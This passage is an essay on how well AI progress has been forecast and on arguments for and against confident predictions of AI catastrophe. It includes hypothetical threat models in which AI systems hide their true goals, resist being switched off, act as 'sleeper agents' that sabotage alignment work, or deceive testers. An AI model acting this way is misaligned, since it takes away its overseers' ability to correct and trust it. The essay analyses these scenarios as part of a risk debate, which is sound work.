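Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly explains where the insight came from. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses an operation like differentiation, which works for polynomials but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then found a substitute for the missing operation and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

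His timeline runs six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. Anyone who said "2035" after that was forecasting something that had already happened. Yudkowsky's complaint that most researchers don't know what the leading group knows applies directly here.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had confirmed that the code compiles and that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. They had also run several independently written checkers on it, including two that come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument. *Verification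 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, lists 175,187 modules, all of which passed.

The simplest explanation for the missed forecasts is that AI let people try ideas faster. Suppose human effort had a 1% chance a year of producing a proof. If AI systems made a hundred times as many attempts of the same quality, the average wait would fall from 100 years to about one. A forecaster who relied on the history of the problem would miss this change. But the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, since in August 650 failed ideas brought Claude no closer to a proof. The October result and Alpöge's guidance seem to have mattered too, and nobody could have included them in a forecast in July.

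Another explanation is that the problem was easier than expected. Häggström regards this as wishful thinking. Soares accepted the point but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. The explanation also doesn't excuse the forecasters, who should have allowed for their uncertainty about how hard the problem was.

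Some people may since have gone too far the other way. The most famous problem still open is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the price on a real-money prediction market for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. To justify that rise, the proof would have to be at least 19 times as likely if somebody resolves P versus NP by then as if nobody does. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction but also thinks 5% was too low to begin with, in which case much weaker evidence could justify the new price.

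### LEAP and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, was solved in the next 25 years. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. LEAP has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies.

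The median expert gave a 20.4% chance of a solution by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. Both groups gave higher odds for later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found a median of 60% among experts for 2040, although a quarter of them said 30% or less and another quarter said at least 81%.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explained his reasoning in an interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the base rate, which was discouraging because the problems were roughly 100 years old on average and mathematicians had solved only one. He was unsure how much weight to give AI scores on mathematics tests. He reminded himself that tasks people find extremely hard can be easy for computers, and vice versa. He also imagined that his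 forecast had failed, asked what would have caused it, and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, so Mayland spent much of his effort deciding whether to take him seriously. Press coverage later suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a liquid or gas always have smooth solutions.

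Hassabis was right to do so. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026 (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). He had named the wrong company, but his date was only a couple of months off. A stronger solution followed on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

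However, LEAP's question depends on when the Clay Institute recognises a solution, not when somebody finds one. The institute does so only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland noticed this and gave 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. With the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the award. Mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary.

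So the panel's 20% is less wrong than it looks. A forecaster who was 40% sure of a solution, but thought the institute had only an even chance of acting in time, would have answered 20%. The question could still resolve as "no". If it resolves as "yes", Mayland's Brier score will be 0.36 and the median panellist's 0.64. Few forecasters are likely to have considered the further problem of who should get the prize money. The institute's president said that the prize rules predate AI, and according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute had still not decided in early December who should get the money for the Riemann hypothesis.

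### Forecasts that followed a trend

People have made much better forecasts when they could extrapolate from a series of measurements. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would score on five tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
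|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Only the Cybench forecast was badly off. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they weren't typical of experts. But those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The main difference from the tournament may be the horizon. These forecasters were predicting one year ahead and could see the previous year's scores, while the tournament's participants were predicting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT came out.

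METR's time horizons, which *AI 2027* relies on, are the most widely used trend of this kind. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR put the time horizon at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. In November 2026, it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours.

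Extending the seven-month trend for those 20 months would have given a forecast of about 7 hours, and extending the four-month trend would have given 32 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed to new and harder tasks, but both forecasts were right about the direction and one was close to the actual number. Nobody could have been sure in March 2025 which trend to use. Farmer and Lafond's formula describes this difficulty with short records.

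LEAP's panellists seem to have chosen the slower trend. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

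Forecasters couldn't have used METR's graph to date a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they would have needed to know how long the proof would take a skilled person, and no person had ever proved it. But the trend did suggest in 2025 that AI would be doing far longer tasks by late 2026. That was a reason to widen the range of dates for hard problems, and the forecasters who were still predicting 2059 in late 2025 don't seem to have widened theirs enough.

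### Why most of the misses ran the same way

Most forecasts that were badly wrong about AI's abilities were too pessimistic. The tournament is the best evidence of this, because the institute chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The Riemann hypothesis became a popular example after it was proved, partly because the proof was such a surprise. Few people will cite clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question with a deadline of July 2025. The 73 people who answered it put the chance at 1%, and no AI system solved one of the problems by the deadline.

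Optimists have made wrong forecasts too, so selective quotation can make either side look foolish. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute compares his forecast with its panel's forecasts of much slower progress. On the other side, in September 2024, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis.

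The misses also come disproportionately from mathematics, and Tao gives reasons why AI should be unusually good at it. People agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one. A proof requires no experiments or equipment, and much of the existing literature is digital. AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of other uses. Tao thinks AI still performs poorly on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data, so on his account the Riemann proof is a poor reason to abandon Brooks's forecasts about robot hands.

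Yudkowsky draws a much more alarming conclusion from a similar observation. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of AI research can be tested this way. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are "clean", with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't establish that AI can do all the work of an AI researcher.

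People who accurately forecast what AI can do may still misjudge its effects. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey were close on most of the tests, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

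The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the tournament's better short-run forecasters held distinctive views about catastrophe. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. Having been too pessimistic about AI's abilities did not predict whether a participant thought extinction more or less likely. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

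## Confidence that advanced AI will end in catastrophe

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander listed estimates of the chance of disaster from various people who worry about AI. The philosopher Will MacAskill said 3%, Christiano said 10–20%, and Yudkowsky seemed to think it was over 90%. Alexander's own estimate was about 33%, though he admitted going back and forth more than he can justify. In the tournament, people's forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction, so these numbers have to be judged mainly by the arguments for them.

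### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into easy calls and hard calls. In one of their examples, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, you can be almost sure that your lottery ticket will lose even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. They treat the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard call. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's online supplement, they point out that in 2021 Metaculus users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, but in 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. The easy call, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

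The best argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe starts from how developers train AI systems. They use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI trained to bake cakes that really wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this goal 94%, and some strange crystal satisfies it 99.9%. If the AI is clever, it knows that people would retrain it for making crystals, so it bakes cakes until nobody can stop it.

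An AI could come into conflict with people without hating them, because money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, and people compete for the first two and control the third. If the AI is also far more capable than people at everything, it should win, much as a strong chess program beats a beginner. On this view, things can go wrong in so many ways that a forecaster can predict catastrophe without knowing which one will happen.

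Christiano accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to behave well in training. He also thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running somewhere. His estimate of the risk is lower because he doubts that the world will get into that position.

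A forecast of extinction needs roughly the following premises.

| Premise | Is it a forecast about discoveries? |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | Yes, in AI capability |
| Nobody learns in time how to give it the intended goals | Yes, in alignment |
| The goals it has instead lead it to take power from people | Partly, since training methods may change |
| It can defeat humanity and any AI systems on humanity's side | Partly, since both sides may have new technology |
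| Governments and companies don't stop the project first | Mostly about politics |
| Losing control leads to extinction, not to something milder | Mostly about what the AI would do |

The book's central claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*), so it assumes the first premise and most of the second. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic to the book, agrees with the claim except for adding "probably" before "dies". But Yudkowsky has also made the forecast without these conditions. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, he called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

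We can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we can count the tickets and the draw is random. Soares similarly claims that most of the possible outcomes of AI are ruin. But developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. Most ways of putting car parts together don't produce a working car, yet most new cars start, because engineers choose the arrangement. So we can infer little from the number of bad goals an AI could have until we know how well developers can steer away from them.

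People who expect developers to steer AI badly often cite evolution, which selected our ancestors for having offspring but produced people who use contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, since developers can deliberately shape training. He expects that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, at least within the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might stop working for minds far beyond that range. He says this supports a "much more tentative conclusion", since it is hard to tell whether the comparison favours a good or a bad outcome.

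### Multiplying the steps

Someone who gives each of seven necessary steps a 90% chance should give the conclusion only a 48% chance, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, they would need to be about 98.5% sure of each step. The probability used for each step has to be its probability given that all the earlier ones have happened.

Critics of the book often make this objection less formally. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and asks for extraordinary evidence. But critics need to estimate how likely each step is, because if each of seven steps is 99% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all seven hold is still about 93%.

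Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in 2021. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. He gave a 65% chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that, if both were true, safe systems would be much harder to make than dangerous ones that people would still be tempted to use.

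These three probabilities multiply to about 21%. The argument has three more steps: the systems seek power and do great damage, the damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power, and this counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which implies that he gave the last three steps a combined probability of about 24%. In May 2022, he raised the total to more than 10%.

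He warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". They were lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. But he also suspected the numbers might be too high, because the story felt like one very specific way things could go, and such stories usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also already worried about AI, which gave him another reason to consider a lower number.

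The forecaster Sempere explains his doubts about confident predictions of AI catastrophe in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He put the chance of doom at around 10% and thought that 70% or 80% within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect". He distrusts long chains of reasoning with vague concepts, because a small mismatch between a concept and reality can make a conclusion wrong several steps later. He also thinks that many of the original arguments were about imagined systems quite unlike language models, and that nobody has carefully worked out which of them still apply.

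He also worries about which arguments people get to hear. A small, clever group has spent years building the case for catastrophe, while people who find the idea absurd work on other things, so nobody puts the same effort into the case against. The case for catastrophe can then look stronger than it is. This is a reason to lower the 95% estimate, but it doesn't show by how much, since early supporters of a correct but unpopular theory would be in the same position. The shortage of critics is also probably less severe now, because he wrote before the 2025 book and its hostile reviews.

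### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying steps like this is usually a mistake. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to get through and given him a 50% chance at each, which makes about 1.6% overall (0.5⁶). By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would get through the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

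Yudkowsky identifies three errors people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They forget how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. They ignore other ways to reach the same result. They are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so a sceptic can make the total arbitrarily low by adding stages.

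The first error can be large. Suppose Trump had a 10% chance of being an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance of being an ordinary one, with a 45% chance of passing each. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%. But his chance of passing all six is about 8%, five times the 1.6% we get by multiplying six 50% chances together. If he passes the first four, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the fifth is about 79%.

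Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* applies the criticism to AI. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

Soares gave his own probabilities for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument: the systems become feasible by 2070 (85%), safe ones are much harder to make than unsafe ones (95%), and the unsafe ones then cause a catastrophe (95%). Multiplied together, these come to 77%. When he estimated all six steps, he got 69%. He thought both results were too low, but the number of steps doesn't seem to be the main source of the disagreement, because doubling it changed his answer by 8 points, while he and Carlsmith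 were 72 points apart.

They didn't differ much about timing either. If we assume the systems become feasible by 2070, Soares's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to about 90% and Carlsmith's to only about 8%. The remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is and what happens if it fails, and pointing out a fallacy can't resolve it.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many steps. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. He looked for something that might link the steps of the AI argument, as Trump's strength linked the stages of the primary, but he couldn't see why the difficulty of alignment should be correlated with early arrival dates or a poor response from society. The best candidate he could find was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". This may matter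 more than it sounds, because if the first few steps happened as Yudkowsky predicted, we should trust him more about the rest.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it makes it easy to dismiss any argument with several stages without finding an error in it. One recalled that the top forecasters in a large forecasting tournament routinely broke questions into stages. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* may dismiss an argument this way. It replies to a blogger who divided the argument for doom into five stages and arrived at a low probability. Its objection is that five stages at 90% each give only 59%, and at 80% only about a third. But those totals are correct if the stage probabilities are, so a sound objection would have to show that at least one stage's probability should be higher.

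When forecasters carefully break an outcome into steps and keep getting low probabilities, the method may be biased, or the outcome may really need many things to happen. Sempere thinks forecasters should give some weight to both explanations, which seems sensible. He complains that people around him expected him to accept only the first.

### Whether survival is the outcome with many steps

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares complains that people think he expects catastrophe only under a narrow set of conditions. He believes that survival is the outcome that requires narrow conditions, and he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

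He lists what has to go right to avoid catastrophe. There must be a way to use early AI systems to protect the world from later, dangerous ones, and a leading organisation must know of it and have enough time to carry it out. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have the actual system to study. The organisation must then tell a real solution from a fake one under enormous pressure, and must not leak the technology to someone less careful.

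His comments on Carlsmith's report illustrate the effect with numbers he says aren't his own. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60% respectively. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, so a person could be moderately hopeful about each requirement and still think survival unlikely.

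Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require meeting all three requirements. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or a good one might succeed in 15 years. If humanity still had a one-in-four chance of surviving whenever any requirement failed, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 42%. Soares similarly concedes that, on his own longer list, a good enough technical solution could make up for badly run organisations.

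He also sees that he might be making the mistake he accuses others of, since things that have to go right can be correlated too. He replies that they are correlated mainly through humanity's competence, which he rates very low. He admits that however many requirements he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. His figure therefore comes from his strong confidence that people won't soon become much more competent about AI than they have been about, for example, pandemics, rather than from the length of the list.

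*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how lists of alternatives can mislead as easily as lists of requirements. If there are ten independent ways for AI to destroy us and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. Someone who overestimates each chance at 20% gets 89%. Pessimists can also always raise the total by thinking of more ways, just as sceptics can always lower an estimate by thinking of more required steps.

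*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, suggests a better question than Carlsmith's, which was how likely we are to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would ask how likely we are to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because until then the danger returns with every new system.

If each of 20 successive generations of AI had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 46%. To keep the total down to 3%, the risk from each generation would have to be about 0.15%. The generations aren't independent, since a safe one is evidence about the next. But someone who is 97% sure that everything will be fine needs a reason to think that the risk is very small each time or soon goes away, and the number of steps in the pessimists' argument doesn't provide one.

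### Solutions that nobody has thought of yet

Suppose there are ten possible routes to alignment, including some nobody has thought of, and each has a 5% chance of working in time. A pessimist would be right to say that any one of them will probably fail. The chance that all ten fail depends on how far they share the same reasons for failing.

| How the routes are linked | Chance that at least one works |
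|---|---|
| Each succeeds or fails independently | 40% |
| 50% chance that a shared obstacle blocks them all; otherwise each has an independent 10% chance | 33% |
| 90% chance that a shared obstacle blocks them all; otherwise each has an independent 50% chance | 10% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 5% |

Each route has a 5% chance in every row, but 90% confidence in failure is justified only in the last two rows. A person that confident therefore needs to know of an obstacle that blocks nearly every route, including routes nobody has proposed yet.

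Christiano thinks Yudkowsky doesn't have this knowledge. "Alignment hopes, like alignment concerns, can be disjunctive," he writes, and he accuses Yudkowsky of treating the two differently. In his view, Yudkowsky is open-minded about the tricks a future AI might discover but judges alignment research by the versions people can describe today. Yudkowsky often finds a flaw in one way of carrying out an idea and becomes pessimistic about the whole idea, although future researchers could carry it out differently.

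Soares partly agrees. In his exchange with Carlsmith, he said that most of his hope for the future comes from the possibility of a surprise he hasn't thought of, but he doesn't think this amounts to much hope.

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence that alignment is hard comes from years of working on it at MIRI without success. MIRI looked for a precise description of corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and didn't find one. Christiano considers this weak evidence because very few people had worked on alignment when he wrote in 2022, and because MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. The same small group made the attempts and shared many assumptions, so the failures may also have had a common cause. If so, they are weaker evidence about approaches that don't share those assumptions.

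But Alexander's essay describes a good candidate for a shared obstacle. It discusses four hopes that look separate but all involve AI systems at least as clever as human geniuses and not yet able to kill everyone. These systems might solve alignment for us. Their failures might help us build up fixes, one generation at a time, or might scare people into slowing down. The systems might also help us prepare defences, such as vaccines against the pathogens that a more dangerous AI could make.

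For the pessimist, all four plans could fail together, even though they seem to have little in common, if the AI systems helping with them were secretly misaligned. These systems, which Alexander calls sleeper agents, would offer a convincing solution that didn't work, hide the failures that might have taught or frightened us, and sabotage the defences.

Whether AI could help solve alignment depends partly on how easily people can check solutions they couldn't have found themselves. Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research. Alexander gives the example of calculus, which took someone of Newton's ability to invent, though anyone can confirm that it gives the right answers. A pessimistic friend reminded him that many students can follow Newton's theory of gravity, but it took Einstein to notice that it was slightly wrong. Some alignment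 methods should be easier to check than others. For example, if an AI proposed a tool for reading other AI systems' goals, researchers could test it on many systems whose goals they already knew.

The speed of progress also affects how closely the routes are linked. If AI went from well below human genius to far above it in a single step, there would be no helpers, and all four of Alexander's hopes would fail at once. Alexander says some people think the whole disagreement comes down to whether progress will be that sudden. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he calls Yudkowsky's belief in sharp jumps "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". AI capabilities have improved smoothly, which is some evidence for Christiano's view. It is weaker evidence about deception, because an AI's ability to hide its goals could improve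 quickly without affecting its score on a programming test.

Yudkowsky's most general argument for a shared obstacle is that people have to align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first try. Christiano agrees, but he objects that Yudkowsky often shifts from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything from experiments beforehand. Researchers can already produce small examples of alignment failures and study them. But no experiment on a weak system can fully test how a method will work on one that could defeat us. This limits every route to some extent, though I don't expect it to limit them all equally.

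### Whether a warning would help

Even if no alignment method works yet, a frightening failure might make people more careful before it is too late. Soares expected humanity to waste any such warning. He compared the COVID-19 pandemic to a $10 trillion warning, after which governments still hadn't banned risky experiments on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but noted that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters, did a lot to hold back nuclear power. Soares accepted that an AI that killed 50 million people might change things, but he thought it unlikely that an AI would be able to kill that many people but not everyone.

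Alexander isn't too optimistic about warnings either. He thinks that if one cake-making robot went wrong, people might say all the others were still doing a great job. But he became a little more hopeful after seeing how much people were alarmed by the comparatively mild misbehaviour of Bing, Microsoft's chatbot. The pandemic also convinced him that people can switch very quickly from underreacting to overreacting, and that they may then adopt whatever plan somebody has ready.

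Soares and Alexander draw different lessons from the same pandemic, probably because Soares is thinking of lasting precautions and Alexander is thinking of the first reaction. If alignment needs many years of work, the lasting precautions matter more. But one pandemic is weak evidence about how governments would respond to an AI that had tried to kill people.

Small failures may help less in AI than in other fields. Christiano points out that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what breaks. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but less so for scientists, who can still choose to study the failures.

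Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before anyone releases a system, unless the system successfully deceives the testers. He isn't sure how common successful deception would be, especially since developers will probably be looking for it. The more common it is, the less evidence of alignment a passed test provides, because a misaligned model is more likely to pass too.

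### Premises that could support a credence above 90%

Some of the premises justify high confidence. It is reasonable to be more than 90% sure that today's methods don't let developers reliably choose an AI's goals, because we can see those methods failing. Even Christiano, who is fairly hopeful, thinks that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of changes. One could also be more than 90% sure that humanity would lose to an AI that was far better than people at everything and had no capable AI systems working against it.

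The claim is weaker for the AI systems that people are likely to build first. Carlsmith points out that an AI that outperforms the best individuals may not outperform large organisations with good technology, including their own AI systems. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares, defended the stronger claim by citing Go, where about a year passed between the first AI victory over a professional and the last professional victory over the best AI. That was fast, but winning at Go doesn't require factories, secrecy or access to other people's computers.

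The step from losing control to extinction is also less certain than the book's title suggests. Carlsmith counts humanity's permanent loss of power as a catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. Alexander imagines misaligned systems that find it more useful to trade with people than to fight them. He also notes that an AI that killed everyone before it controlled the power plants would soon lose its electricity. An AI far more capable than humans might eventually run its own power plants and have no use for trade, so extinction could still be the most likely result. But someone who is 95% sure of losing control and 90% sure that this leads to extinction is only about 86% sure of extinction.

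The premise that nobody will solve alignment in time is the hardest to hold with such confidence, because it depends on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a working solution. The chance that superintelligence will arrive before a solution is then 90% if it is two years away, 60% if it is ten years away, and 36% if it is 20 years away. A forecaster who considers the three dates equally likely should be about 62% sure that no solution will come in time.

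Yudkowsky and Soares say that the date when advanced AI will arrive is a hard call. If so, they can't assume a short deadline, so their confidence has to come from thinking that a solution is extremely unlikely in any given year. To be 90% sure that nobody will find one within 20 years, they would need to put the yearly chance at about 0.5%. They could also argue that alignment needs many slow steps in sequence, but then they would have to know roughly how many. The date matters a lot in Soares's own 77% estimate of catastrophe, where most of the chance of survival came from the possibility that we have more time than he expects. He told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds of survival if AGI arrived after 2070.

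## What follows from not being able to predict

People who think a 90% chance of catastrophe is too confident still have to decide what to believe instead. People disagree about what follows if nobody can say how hard alignment is or when superintelligence will arrive. Some find this uncertainty reassuring, while others think it makes catastrophe as likely as not. Some want governments to ignore all such probabilities, and others want forecasters to average over the possibilities.

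### Unpredictability as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen drew the reassuring conclusion in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press later reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen writes that when printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would change, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He thinks nobody is good at predicting the long-term effects of such technologies, so the right response to a forecast of extinction is "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He also thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated new world would hold together.

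Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He said he had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three possible readings.

On the first reading, events that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, and an uncertain argument isn't enough to move us far from that base rate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument. It puts the base rate for human extinction at zero and concludes that estimates of the risk from technology should start there.

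Alexander answers by imagining an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. No alien starship has ever killed anyone, but few people would find that comforting. The base rate also depends on the reference class. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one and replaced it, which suggests a rate near 100%. This second class is shaky, since some of those species coexisted for a long time and nobody knows exactly why the older ones died out. But he only needs it to show that choosing one class over the other requires an argument.

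The base rate of zero has two further problems. People can only count past extinctions if there haven't been any, so they would get zero however dangerous inventions had been. And under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever evidence arrives. Laplace's rule avoids the second problem. After 100 harmless inventions, it gives a 1 in 102 chance that the next one causes extinction, or about 1%, which is low but still a higher risk of crashing than most people would accept on a flight.

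On the second reading, extinction has about a 1% chance because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures. Alexander lists what the aliens might want, such as to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium. These possibilities aren't equally likely, and some are much more specific than others, so adding more of them doesn't make the ship any safer.

On the third reading, we should assume a danger has no chance of happening until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either. He accepts that "no evidence" can be a good reason for doubt when a base rate supports it. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most drugs don't.

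Mowshowitz, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, objects that extinction could come about in many ways, so it isn't one specific scenario. He also argues that if we knew nothing, we should notice that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would be worthless by human standards. Like Soares's claim that most possible outcomes are ruin, this argument counts possibilities without showing how likely they are.

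Cowen also makes an argument that doesn't require extinction to be unlikely. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and China will build AI if Americans hold back. He made a similar case in a March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*.

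The prospect of China building AGI first could be a good reason for America to go ahead even if the risk is high. Mowshowitz gives an example with numbers he doesn't endorse. If humanity has a 50% chance of dying when America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance when China builds it, America should build it, but nobody should feel calm about it. The argument also depends on forecasts. Cowen predicts that no international agreement is possible and that the good effects of AI will "considerably outweigh the bad", but he can't foresee the balance of effects if nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects.

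### What Cowen asked for later

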